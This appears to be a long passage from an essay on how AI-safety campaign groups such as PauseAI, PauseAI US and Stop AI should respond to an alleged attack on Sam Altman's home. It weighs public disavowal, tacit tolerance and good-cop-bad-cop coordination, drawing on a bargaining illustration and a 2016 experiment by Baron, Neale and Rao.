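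Nate Soares of MIRI described a different problem, one facing politicians who already agree with the campaigners. If people start killing for a cause, he wrote, they make leaders who support it "feel like cowards caving to terrorists." A public disavowal gives those politicians grounds to say they are listening to someone other than the killers.

*Rejecting Violence* predicts that AI companies would respond to attacks by shutting out people who sympathise with safety concerns and treating employees who raise them as possible security threats. Researchers who raise such concerns would therefore also have good reason to avoid any group whose position on violence was unclear.

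The worst of these forecasts have not come true so far. Five months after the attack on Altman's home, congressional offices were showing more interest in PauseAI US. But the attack injured nobody, and the groups under suspicion condemned it at once. Supporters of disavowal can credit the condemnations for this outcome, while people who trust officials to tell the groups apart can say the condemnations made no difference.

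### Three places to draw the line

Supporters of disavowal draw the line in three places. The most permissive version rejects only violence and threats of it. Yudkowsky has worked out the reasoning for this version most fully, because he can't reject all force. He wants an international treaty against superintelligence that governments would enforce, as a last resort by bombing an illegal data centre. He judges force by whether people can predict and avoid it. They can do this with state force because it comes from a few known sources whose rules they can learn, but they can't with a stranger who throws a firebomb.

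A group can reject violence and still chain doors shut, as Stop AI does. Nearly everyone in the movement rejects violence, so a statement against it doesn't help an official distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI.

A stricter position rejects all law-breaking, not only violence. PauseAI and PauseAI US hold their own members to this rule. Outsiders can easily check whether a group follows it, and the group avoids arguing about whether breaking a lock counts as violence. But the rule treats a sit-in like arson unless the group distinguishes them, and a group that applies it only to its own members hasn't disavowed anyone else.

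The strictest version also rejects harsh personal attacks. PauseAI says it avoids them because it believes them "to be unethical", not because they would fail to serve its goals. Mowshowitz reaches a similar rule by weighing the risks of such language against its benefits. He wants campaigners to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying that AI companies "brought this on themselves".

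But Mowshowitz defends frightening statements about cause and effect, provided the speaker believes them. In his view, people may say that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone will die, or call Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, a weapon of mass destruction, but they should not call anyone trying to build superintelligence a mass murderer. He even allows campaigners to accuse someone of not believing their own words, if the evidence is very good. One reader replied that Mowshowitz belittles almost everyone he disagrees with and accuses them of bad faith all the time. Whether or not that is fair, critics can more easily catch someone breaking their own standard when it is strict.

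The second version is probably the most useful for a group that lobbies, because it gives officials information they can check. The third depends much more on the disputed claim that harsh or frightening words lead to violence.

### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, thinks that condemning violent acts is not enough. After the attack he wrote on X that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" was "out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence. The AI Daily Brief reports that he likened the campaigners' condemnations to a "this is not financial advice" disclaimer, which people add to protect themselves before giving the advice anyway. He thought the danger came from how certain the campaigners sound about extinction.

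Weiss-Blatt told AFP that the suspect was radicalised by talk of existential risk, not by worries about jobs or the environment. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people in search of purpose "even without explicit calls for violence".

Her best evidence concerns Stop AI's founders. In an October 2024 podcast interview, Kirchner said that he and his colleagues did not care about their criminal records, because a record doesn't matter to people who will soon be dead. By his own account, his belief in imminent extinction had removed an ordinary reason to obey the law. He was defending nonviolent blockades at the time, but about a year later he allegedly renounced nonviolence. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head" if they were treated with precaution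 proportional to the danger.

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes a more general case in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply, and she compares this with the Islamic State's use of apocalyptic prophecy. But she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. If that many people believe this and almost none of them attack anyone, the belief can't explain much violence by itself.

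Most of the people Abrams quotes, including Altman, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, are not campaigners, and she asks AI leaders to tone down their language. Gizmodo described the companies' warnings as partly a sales tactic. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the columnist Casey Newton asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reported the view that describing AI as inevitable can also make people desperate. If campaigners fell silent, frightened people would still hear from the people building AI that it might kill them. PauseAI says it offers hope of a pause alongside its warnings, which the companies mostly do not.

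Other grievances have also led to violence. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets at the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Fortune (2026) described a broad hostility to AI that is less extreme than the fear of extinction. Weiss-Blatt can fairly answer that the man accused of attacking Altman's home wrote about extinction. But Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows how much PauseAI's language influenced him and how much his existing beliefs led him to join its server.

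Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz also object that the critics want people to stop describing the danger but haven't shown that it isn't real. Yudkowsky says important speech should not be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". This is a good reason to let people say that AI may kill everyone. But it doesn't show that every way of saying it is equally safe, so Mowshowitz's list of phrases to avoid is more useful to a campaigner than a general defence of free speech.

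### Why believers reject violence

According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of Schachtel's essay, Schachtel asks what moral framework lets anyone stop at writing op-eds if the threat really is existential. In December 2026, Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* also noted a gap between campaigners' urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

Yudkowsky answers that violence could not do what the attacker wants. Only a legal ban on superintelligence that binds every country could work, because a system built in Iceland could kill people anywhere. If someone stops an executive, the company appoints another, and if a government ruins one company, its rivals buy the chips. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, but only delay everyone's death slightly. Attacks also make a worldwide ban harder to win because they frighten the public and politicians.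 He writes that desperation does not make violence effective, just as killing puppies will not cure a child's cancer, however certain the parents are of the diagnosis.

One commenter thought the comparison missed how an attacker reasons. An attacker may believe that Altman is helping to drive the race and that removing him would buy time. Yudkowsky's argument covers this, but it rests on his judgement that the delay would be trivial.

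He also says that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but his readers disputed this. One reader who had reviewed the research on protests was 80 per cent confident that violent protests probably don't work, but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. Another suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works.

*Rejecting Violence* also warns that AI companies under threat might classify more of their research and speed up, and that China's government would probably refuse to deal with any movement linked to violence.

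Critics noticed how much of this is about effectiveness. A pseudonymous X user, XLR8Harder, objected that believing violence doesn't work is different from not wanting it. Mowshowitz's answer to this kind of complaint is that people dwell on effectiveness because it is the less obvious point, since nearly everyone already agrees violence is immoral. He says violence would be immoral even if it worked.

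XLR8Harder's point is useful advice for anyone drafting a statement, though as an accusation it is unfair to people who have said many times that violence is both wrong and ineffective. A reader told only that violence fails may decide that his case is the exception, so a group should say first that violence is wrong. Yudkowsky put effectiveness first because he thought some outsiders would not believe campaigners who appealed to their own morals.

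### What disavowal costs

The most discouraging objection is that no disavowal will ever satisfy opponents. Mowshowitz complains of "impossible standards", under which critics attack people for not condemning violence loudly enough or in exactly the right words. He also collected posts that mocked campaigners for condemning it at all, arguing that anyone who truly expected extinction would use force, so peaceful campaigners must be cowards or liars. One user asked Elmore why she didn't go and bomb a data centre. Critics can therefore call a group insincere for rejecting violence or dangerous for not rejecting it. Yudkowsky advises young readers to notice that people who taunt them towards violence must expect to gain from it.

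A group that answers every demand for disavowal lets its opponents choose what it talks about. It would do better to write for undecided readers, publish one clear statement and refer to it when asked. It should say more only when it has a connection to the attacker or information to share. Yudkowsky thinks leaders have some responsibility to ask their people to behave, and that nobody can reasonably expect much more. A speaker quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also declined to blame the AI safety community, but thought that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". Moderating forums is a better use of that effort than issuing another press release.

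A broad definition of unacceptable conduct can also include legitimate criticism. After the attack, Altman wrote that he had underestimated the power of words, and mentioned an "incendiary" article about him published a few days earlier. He later said he regretted using that word. Mowshowitz took him to mean a long *New Yorker* profile, which he thought fair and accurate. If accurate reporting about an executive counts as a contribution to violence, executives could accuse any critic of the same thing. A campaign group that has described attacks on character as a breach of nonviolence will struggle to object. Groups therefore have a strong reason to limit their public condemnations to violence and threats, even if they ask their own members to be polite.

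Disavowal may also publicise the people it condemns. Stop AI once had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to figures Weiss-Blatt takes from *The Register*. If a well-known organisation had denounced it then, many people would have heard of Stop AI for the first time. A group can avoid this by criticising a tactic without naming anyone, as Fournes did when he called disruptive direct action counterproductive. After an alleged crime, the press has already publicised the group, and hiding an old connection rarely works. When Kirchner disappeared, John Sherman, the host of the 2024 podcast, took the interview down, but Weiss-Blatt had already downloaded it.

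## The case for staying separate without condemning

Supporters of tacit tolerance think a moderate group should keep its own name, staff, money and rules, and otherwise leave radical groups alone. A group that has ruled out a tactic for its own members and decides not to campaign against others who use it has made a choice, even if it looks indecisive. In a forum discussion of why few people in AI safety publicly back PauseAI, one commenter was glad that someone was keeping alive a demand that a disaster might one day make popular, but thought that endorsing it straight away would use up political capital. The commenter was discussing a demand, but a group can reason the same way when it makes no comment on a blockade.

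### Nobody knows which tactic works

People in AI safety disagree about what mistakes they have made. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some participants thought the movement had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views, or by advocating an unhelpful pause. Others thought it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading companies, or had ignored policy for too long. In 2026 the heads of those companies were discussing slower development in public. Campaigners may have had little to do with that, but silencing pause advocates in 2024 would have looked like a mistake by then.

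Even a single protest's success is hard to judge. In September 2025 Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and consumed only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, according to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance*. Days after he began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Several news outlets covered the protests, but neither company responded. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the goal was publicity or a change in company policy. A hunger strike also obstructs nobody, so a moderate group that felt obliged to judge every unusual protest would need a new standard for this one.

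A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, which treats the "doomers" as a single movement, questioned whether there could be a single safety plan. A veteran of climate and equality campaigns, writing in *The current AI strategic landscape*, thought everyone should work honestly on what they believe in. The same writer feared there was no time for slow progress, which makes this conclusion less comfortable.

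Not knowing which tactics work is a good reason not to drive one out of the movement, but a weaker reason to stay silent about it, because a group can say it thinks blockades are a mistake and admit that it may be wrong.

### Separate names

Supporters of tolerance also think that a group with its own name and rules has already done most of what it can to avoid blame. Groups can drift further apart without announcing anything. By mid-2026 Elmore had moved from San Francisco to Washington. She told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she had once expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting against the industry, but that it now focused on bringing constituents to meet elected officials. That work puts PauseAI US in contact with congressional aides, few of whom will ever meet anyone from Stop AI.

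People inside the field do tell the campaigners apart. One wrote that they judged Elmore for a tweet they found unreasonable and did not consider her to speak for the movement. But this person already knew who she was. A stranger's impression may come from something no group did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which AI-generated coverage illustrated with a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone, an image that no statement about Stop AI would have changed.

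Condemning a radical group also puts both names in the same news story, which is what the separate names were meant to prevent. This argument fails when the names are nearly identical, so PauseAI could not have used it as a reason not to condemn PauseAI US.

### What quarrels cost

Shapira labelled nine segments of his nearly two-hour interview with Elmore "Beef". Their targets included Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Shapira himself, all of whom think advanced AI could kill everyone. In a later episode, Shapira worried that he and Elmore were becoming the "circular firing squad" they had warned against. Criticizing Mowshowitz takes up time that could be used to tell listeners what Congress should do.

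Quarrels can also drive away supporters. In the discussion of her post *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, Elmore told effective altruists that she was writing them off to focus on the "moral majority". A reader replied that they had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and did not think it wise to write off people like them. Someone else cited a survey of the forum's users in which 13 per cent wanted artificial general intelligence never to be built, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event or threshold arrived. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up. About six in ten of the people she was dismissing therefore shared some version of her aim. The donor did not threaten to stop giving, so the exchange shows only a risk of losing support.

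### Rude but nonviolent critics

One could use that story as a reason to disown Elmore, since she offended the donor. Supporters of tolerance would answer that she breaks no laws and that a movement can put up with bad manners. Elmore told Shapira that she had called Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined Anthropic, a "sellout". In her newsletter in June 2026, she wrote that hesitating to correct people who build dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort".

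Some insiders welcome this kind of criticism. When Elmore, in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, accused people of thinking well of themselves for their "corrupt relationships" with the industry, someone who had worked at OpenAI agreed with the gist. This person wrote that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might kill everyone. A technical researcher who works with the companies when doing so improves safety also agreed. Both probably had doubts already, so she may have encouraged them more than persuaded them. A writer who covers AI research also interviewed her for *The moral critic of the AI industry* because she had become an important advocate of a non-technical solution.

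Other readers found Elmore unfair. In the comments on her *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, one hoped that effective altruists and PauseAI could exchange ideas, and Elmore replied that she already knew their arguments and they were wrong. Another objected that she addressed a varied community as though it held one opinion. She may well have lost more people than she gained, though nobody has counted. But a group that expels people for rudeness needs someone to decide what counts as rude. Transformer also argues that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants, and any broad movement will include people its founders find embarrassing.

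### A sensible wing and an activist wing

One commenter in an online debate about PauseAI thought moderates need the activists, despite believing that PauseAI was mistaken and that a pause could make things worse by pushing researchers towards more efficient algorithms. The argument borrows an idea from negotiation theory, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is what each side has if talks fail. Officials who ignore a movement with no radical wing face only more polite requests, but if a radical wing is trying to recruit from the moderates, officials who refuse to compromise send it new members. The commenter therefore wanted the "sensible" movement to keep its distance from the "activist" one, and planned to belong to the sensible side. The arrangement would need no agreement between the two.

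Another participant pointed out that Martin Luther King used the words "direct action" for his own campaign, which included sit-ins and marches that obstructed streets. The commenter then clarified that the helpful fringe was one willing to use violence or destroy property, a position that is much harder to defend. Such a fringe gets its leverage from what officials fear will happen if they refuse, and they fear arson far more than a chained door. Nearly everyone in AI safety rejects violence, and without it most of that leverage disappears. Moderates can still hope that nonviolent disruption draws attention to the cause, and decline to help suppress it, but this is a weaker position than the commenter's.

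### Would expelling people make them more dangerous?

After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI gave a different reason for keeping activist groups going. Frightened people look for ways to act, it argued, and an organised movement offers them protests, petitions and lobbying. Without one, they would still be frightened but would act alone, "without community, without accountability and without anyone urging restraint".

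PauseAI made the argument to defend itself, not Stop AI, but it applies to any group that keeps its members nonviolent. It may apply better to Stop AI, because a petition does little to satisfy someone who wants to do something drastic. Before he joined the AI campaign, Reichstadter had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion decision. He met Kirchner through PauseAI, and they bonded over the direct action that it forbids. The ban did not isolate them, because they had each other and could start their own group.

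The argument counts both for and against expelling members. Someone who is expelled loses the people who might have calmed him down, and the group no longer knows what he is doing. Stop AI's members stayed in contact with Kirchner after expelling him, but only until the evening before he disappeared. But PauseAI's argument also depends on accountability, and a group that never expels anyone can't enforce its rules. The member whom Kirchner had allegedly assaulted also needed protection. Groups should therefore expel people for dangerous conduct, not for their opinions or manners, and someone should try to stay in touch with them afterwards if it is safe.

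PauseAI had not expelled the man accused of the April attack from its server before the attack. But he had posted there only about once every three weeks, which suggests that the open chat server gave him very little community. If the outlet argument is right, groups need to do more for anxious newcomers than let them join a forum. Nobody can count the people whom marching kept from doing something worse, so the argument remains plausible but untested.

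### Elmore's case against unity

Tolerance is easiest to justify between groups that want the same thing, and Elmore denies that people in AI safety do. In the title of an essay on infighting, she declared that the Judean People's Front "should not just get along" with its near-namesake, a reference to the feuding rebel groups in *Monty Python's Life of Brian* that nobody can tell apart. She told Shapira that some people would call fights between near-allies the "narcissism of small differences", but that in some ways these conflicts are "the most real". Once people have set aside their other disagreements, she said, they can see the one thing that really divides them.

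Elmore thinks elected governments should decide what happens with advanced AI, through democracy and diplomacy. She believes safety staff at Anthropic want to reach the new era safely but don't ask who will control it, and she likened this to a coup against everyone on Earth. She doesn't see people who are reluctant to halt AI development as milder allies, because she can't understand why anyone would refuse to stop a speeding train first and perhaps restart it later. In a forum exchange about slavery, she distinguished freeing slaves from abolishing the institution, and said that this difference in goals was the point.

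This is a good reason not to fake agreement. But it mostly concerns people who are moderate in their demands, and gives little guidance on how to treat groups that break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and PauseAI US wants a halt, but their oldest quarrel is over tactics. Elmore's own organisation has come close to tacitly tolerating Stop AI, stating that the two are separate without condemning the group. She directs much of her public anger at law-abiding people in and around the companies. Her principle also gives PauseAI as much right to denounce her as she has to denounce Yudkowsky.

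### Lermen's objection

In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen accepts that a radical position can make a sensible one look moderate, but warns that moderates can make the same position look radical by comparison. Someone who wants to discredit a sensible position can do so by introducing a milder one.

He illustrates this with explorers in a cave where rocks are falling. One group wants to go deeper to find treasure, another wants to leave immediately, and the moderates propose helmets and a more gradual descent. When a big rock falls, the explorers might have turned back, but instead the moderates finally persuade the reckless group to wear helmets. The moderates get a deal, and everyone stays in the cave, including the explorers who had warned of the danger all along.

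The moderates in Lermen's story also mock the "cave doomers", so they disavow people as well as settle for too little. Moderates who stay silent at least don't help push radicals out of the debate. The story also assumes that the cave is close to collapse and that everyone could walk out, while legislators doubt both that AI is dangerous and that a pause is feasible. If they won't agree to a pause, more modest safety measures are still worth having, as helmets would be for people who won't leave the cave.

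Still, the danger he describes is real. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools for slowing development later, and many of them did not want a pause. A critic could fault them for this, but a pause would need the same tools, and PauseAI itself has argued for building a "pause button" before everyone agrees on when to press it. A settlement that makes a later halt easier is therefore worth much more than one that only makes continued development look responsible. When moderates accept a deal, they can reduce the danger by saying what it leaves unsolved.

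### What each side learns from its work

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops safety measures that AI companies could adopt, thinks moderates have one large advantage. By "radicals" he means those who advocate costly restrictions, such as PauseAI and MIRI, though both groups use moderate tactics. By "moderates" he means people who look for cheap measures and try to persuade companies to adopt them.

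Shlegeris, in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, accepts that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies. But he says their audience makes them reason more carefully. Company staff know the subject, notice when he is bluffing and attack the weak parts of his arguments, and he expects some of them to change his mind. He can also see whether they do what he asks. Campaigners mostly address officials and members of the public who know little about AI and whose attention they need to get. He thinks this makes campaigners careless and easier for false allies to fool.

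He does not conclude that moderates have the right strategy. He attributes some of the split to specialisation, says he is excited about many radical projects, and can imagine working on them himself. This is friendlier than tacit tolerance requires. He also says his job spares him from having to ally with activists who happen to agree with him.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing things that sound moderate. He cited two reports from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. One put the median date for artificial general intelligence at 2050, and the other, by Carlsmith, estimated the risk at 5 per cent. Other readers corrected some details of his account, and he accepted the corrections. One pointed out that examples of moderates being wrong do not refute a claim about a particular advantage of their work. Another said that Shlegeris was defending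 moderate strategies while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, and that people can have one without the other.

A more damaging reply compared Shlegeris to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Physicists get even better feedback than he does, but physics is not where to look for a way to govern AI. How to persuade a company to spend slightly more on safety is an easier question than how to change the rules for the whole industry. Commenters also argued that coalition politics matters more than technical detail in a company's biggest decisions, and that people find it hard to see their friends as doing harm. When someone asked for concrete successes, the answer was that companies were researching AI control (ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do) and had some plans to adopt it. In her June newsletter, Elmore wrote that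 the most accurate map is worthless without soldiers to act on it, and dismissed talk of "good epistemics" as code for coming from the right background.

Shlegeris's account gives moderates a reason to be slow to condemn others' tactics as ineffective. Someone who spends the day with company engineers learns little about how a blockade affects the public, and a blockade organiser learns little about what a company would concede. Either can still object to a tactic on moral grounds.

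### When silence is not acceptable

Moderate groups can't tolerate a credible threat of violence. A threat is credible if, for example, someone has named a target or tried to get a weapon, or has renounced nonviolence after assaulting a colleague. An ambiguous post usually calls for a question or a warning from a moderator. A group that stays silent about a credible threat withholds information that the police and the possible victims need. Stop AI warned both about Kirchner, although it had more to lose than any other group. A moderate organisation that learned the same thing about someone in Stop AI should also warn them, and it could do so without condemning Stop AI.

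A group can't claim to be separate if it gives radicals money, equipment or a place to meet. If someone it knows is accused of an attack, it should say what the connection was, as PauseAI did in April, because outsiders will otherwise guess. Publishing executives' home addresses is much worse than rude because it helps anyone who wants to hurt them.

Some nonviolent protests could still injure people. Chaining a door shut, for example, is dangerous if there is a fire and those inside have no other way out. A moderate group that prefers to stay silent about blockades should therefore decide in advance to speak up when a protest puts people at serious risk, even if no one has been hurt.

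## The case for deliberate good-cop–bad-cop coordination

A moderate group that tolerates a blockade may benefit from it, but leaves the timing, target and demands to the blockaders. Supporters of coordination think this wastes most of the potential benefit. If the two groups agreed in advance, the blockaders could pick the company the moderates were negotiating with, make the same demand, and leave once the company granted it.

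Nobody has produced evidence that any AI safety group deliberately coordinates this way. Onlookers have suggested it, such as the commenter who wanted Elmore to run a separate confrontational wing. Another commenter on PauseAI's break with PauseAI US described a pattern in which an extreme group and a moderate group emerge with the same goal. The extreme group widens the range of acceptable opinion, and the moderate group takes advantage of that. According to that commenter, the leaders don't need an explicit agreement, only a shared understanding of who plays which role.

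In the first suggestion, the bad cop speaks harshly but breaks no laws. PauseAI US obeys the law, so if it and PauseAI agreed that one would scold and the other would soothe, the worst result would be embarrassment. An agreement with a group like Stop AI, whose members chain doors shut, would be much more serious because the moderates would share responsibility for those actions.

### What disruption buys

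Some invented numbers illustrate the bargaining argument. Suppose a moderate group asks a company to publish its safety tests. Refusing would harm the company by 2 units through criticism, while agreeing would harm it by 4 through staff time and lost secrecy. If the company faces only polite requests, it will refuse.

Now add a radical group whose disruption costs the company 10 if it happens. Let q be the probability of disruption after a refusal, and r the probability of disruption after a deal. On average, refusing costs 2 + 10q and granting costs 4 + 10r. The company grants the request only if

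4 + 10r < 2 + 10q,

which means that q − r must be greater than 0.2.

| Chance of disruption after refusal (q) | Chance of disruption after a deal (r) | Cost of refusing | Cost of granting | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Refuses |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 | 7 | Grants |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 | 10 | Refuses |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 11 | 13 | Refuses |

When q equals r, the threat gives the company no reason to sign, because the radicals cause it the same extra loss whether it signs or refuses. Making the radicals more active doesn't help, as the last row shows. Moderates can only offer a reduction in disruption, and they can't offer that if the radicals will turn up regardless.

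The same arithmetic limits what moderates can ask for. Since q − r can't be more than 1, this company won't accept anything that costs it 12 or more to avoid disruption costing 10. Publishing safety tests would cost it far less than that, but halting work on its most advanced models might cost it 100, and no arrangement with the blockaders would make that worthwhile. Coordination therefore suits the cheap safety measures that Shlegeris's moderates seek better than the halt that PauseAI wants, unless the disruption is far more damaging than a blocked door.

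Moderates could also win without radicals. If public criticism of a refusal hurt the company by 5 instead of 2, the company would publish its tests. Anyone proposing coordination should compare it with putting the same effort into making refusal more embarrassing.

### An experiment with a funded bad cop

Three Stanford business scholars ran the closest test of this idea. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) studied "private politics", in which campaigners press companies directly instead of going through a legislature. They built a model with two companies and two activist groups, then had people play the parts online.

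The companies, Adcom and Tracker, had technology that identified internet users for advertisers. A cooperative group called PrivacyPlus could endorse one of them in return for better privacy protection. A confrontational group called Stryker would then campaign against the other, using social media to drive away its advertisers until it gave in. The companies competed for PrivacyPlus's endorsement with offers measured in the advertising revenue they would give up.

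The endorsement is worth $20 to each company, so a company that wins it with an offer of x ends up with 20 − x. A company that loses suffers the harm h of Stryker's campaign. Each company will keep raising its offer until the two outcomes are equally good, when x = 20 + h. If the threatened harm is $30, both companies should offer $50. PrivacyPlus threatens nobody, but it collects $30 because of Stryker's threat and $20 for its own endorsement.

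Baron and colleagues then let PrivacyPlus give Stryker money. Stryker had $10 of its own, enough to do $30 of harm. A gift of $10 raised the harm to $45, and a gift of $20 raised it to $52. The companies' predicted offers rose from $50 to $65 and then to $72. After subtracting the gift, PrivacyPlus would net $50, $55 and $52, so a group that cares only about its own results should give $10. A group that also counts Stryker's results as a success should give $20, because that adds more to the two groups' combined total.

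The researchers recruited players through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and got 837 usable responses. Of the 161 people who played PrivacyPlus, 32 per cent gave Stryker nothing, half gave $10 and 17 per cent gave $20. Those who said they wanted the two groups to succeed together gave $11.20 on average, against $4.70 for those who cared only about their own group. Those who thought PrivacyPlus depended on Stryker also gave more. Players' views of how extreme the activists were had little effect on the funding or on the companies' competition for a partner. That suggests players gave the money because of the threat, and not because a harsh group made a mild one look more attractive.

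So a large share of ordinary people, given a common cause and a clear payoff, will fund a bad cop. But the instructions made this easier, because PrivacyPlus players read that their attractiveness to the companies depended on how much harm Stryker could do, and that they were "willing to contribute funds" to its campaign. The companies' offers also rose with the threat, as the model predicted, but the researchers had removed players who lowered an offer when the harm went up, so a rise was close to guaranteed. The players earned between $1 and $1.50 for a few minutes' work and never dealt with each other directly. Baron and colleagues say they meant to measure behaviour within the model, not to test it.

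The rules of the game also guaranteed that Stryker would never attack the company that PrivacyPlus chose, so that company faced no risk of disruption after a deal. Real coordination depends on radicals reliably sparing anyone who signs. The experiment shows what moderates might extract if radicals did so, but it did not test whether they would.

Baron and colleagues warn that "more radical activists may not" back off when moderate ones do. Their example is the animal-rights group PETA, which worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years until 2009. That cooperation didn't protect McDonald's from the Animal Rights Militia, which attacked two of its California outlets in 2004 and did considerable damage.

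PrivacyPlus also gained little by paying. With no gift it could expect an offer of $50, and the best gift left it with $55. Most of its advantage came from Stryker's existence, which cost it nothing and required no agreement. Nobody in the game could punish PrivacyPlus for funding a hostile campaign, but a real group would have to weigh that extra 10% against the risk of a scandal.

### Radicals who reward good behaviour

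Another version of the experiment shows how disruption can give companies a reason to behave without any agreement between activists. Some Stryker players could spend different amounts against each company. Adcom had a basic privacy policy and a mission statement that mentioned privacy, while Tracker had neither. These players spent about $12 against Adcom and $20 or more against Tracker, although the two were equally good targets under the rules.

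A radical group that goes easier on better companies lowers r on its own. Companies can see the pattern, so moderates don't need to speak to anyone. For instance, if AI campaigners blockaded only the companies that refused independent safety testing, a company could learn from the news how to avoid a blockade.

The drawback was that when Stryker could spare Adcom, Adcom had less to fear and conceded less. Its average offer to PrivacyPlus was about $45, compared with $53 from Tracker. Going easy on a company that has made a small improvement rewards the improvement, but it also weakens the bargaining position of anyone asking for further improvements.

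### How negotiating teams do it

The tactic takes its name from police interviews and is also used in commercial bargaining. *Working Together but in Opposition* (Brodt and Tuchinsky, 2000) studied its use by negotiating teams with one harsh member and one friendly one. *The Good Cop, Bad Cop Negotiation Strategy*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, says the tactic works partly because people like those who agree with them, and a demanding partner strengthens that liking. The friendly negotiator also offers a way to avoid the harsh one's terms, which is an example of the contrast effect within a single negotiation.

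Campaign groups differ from a negotiating team in two important ways. Everyone knows that the members of a team work together, so they have no deniability to lose. They also work for the same employer, so when the friendly one signs an agreement, the harsh one is bound by it too. A company that signs an agreement with the Center for AI Safety gets no such commitment from Stop AI. Evidence that the tactic works within a team is therefore weak support for dividing the roles between organisations that say they have nothing to do with each other.

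### Control against deniability

Suppose the director of a moderate group tells a company's lawyers that the blockades will stop if the company signs an agreement. The lawyers will ask how she knows. If she says she can call off the blockaders, she admits to influence over people who are breaking the law, and the lawyers will want to know why she hasn't used it already. If she can't call them off, she is only guessing, and the company has little reason to sign based on a guess.

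She can't avoid this problem by choosing her words carefully. Disruption gives moderates bargaining power only if a deal would calm the radicals, and the more reliably moderates can calm them, the harder it is to deny responsibility for what the radicals do. Moderates with complete control would reduce r to zero but would in effect be organising the blockade, while those with no control would keep their reputation but have nothing extra to offer.

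Partial control can be worse than either full control or none. In the illustration, the company signs if the chance of disruption after a deal is 0.3 and gains nothing by signing if it is 0.4. A moderate group that talks regularly to the blockaders but can't restrain them enough would lose its deniability and still not get the deal. Partial control is probably the most any outside group could achieve with Stop AI, which lost both of its founders in one year, because an understanding with one set of leaders might not outlast them.

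The radicals would also need a reason to stop. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, so it would gain almost nothing if a company published its safety tests. Its members might accept a smaller win as a step forward, or they might think the moderates had sold them out. The environmentalist David Brower, who led the Sierra Club through its fights against dams, named Glen Canyon Dam as his greatest defeat or regret. He was still sorry about it in 1995, even though his side had accepted it in exchange for keeping another dam out of Dinosaur National Monument.

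Company executives may worry that giving in once will teach other groups that blockades work. If they expect new demands after a deal, r is higher than the moderates think, whatever the current blockaders have promised. Executives can also choose a different good cop. When activists backing the Forest Stewardship Council pressured the American timber industry, its trade association and several other nonprofits set up a rival scheme with its own standards. If a moderate group had arranged that pressure, it would have helped other groups get the deal.

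Radicals can remove part of the problem by announcing their own terms. If Stop AI said publicly that it would leave alone any company that met a particular condition, the company could judge that promise by the group's record. Moderates could then press for the same condition without making promises on Stop AI's behalf, which would preserve their deniability. This works only if the radicals would settle for the condition, and Stop AI's published demand leaves little room for that.

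### A deal that drains the radicals' support

A deal can also reduce disruption when moderates have no contact with the radicals. Blockades need people willing to be arrested, donors to pay fines, and some public sympathy. If a company or government makes a real concession, some of those people may decide the problem is being dealt with and stop helping. Moderates can honestly tell officials that they don't know what the blockaders will do, but that fewer people will join the blockades if the grievance is smaller.

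This is by far the best version of the argument because a moderate group can make it in public. But the approach is slower and less certain to work. The company gives something up immediately, while support for the radicals may take months to fall, and one frightening news story could revive it. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped in 2026 after alarming news about AI. If people join more out of fear of AI than anger at a particular company, one company's concession may not reduce recruitment much.

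The activists who remain after a deal may also be the most determined. In the illustration, suppose a deal cuts the chance of disruption from 0.6 to 0.2, but the remaining activists do 25 units of damage instead of 10. The company then loses 4 + 5 = 9 if it grants the demand and 8 if it refuses, so it is better off refusing. Whether this happens in practice depends on which activists leave, and moderates who have deliberately stayed away from them are poorly placed to predict that.

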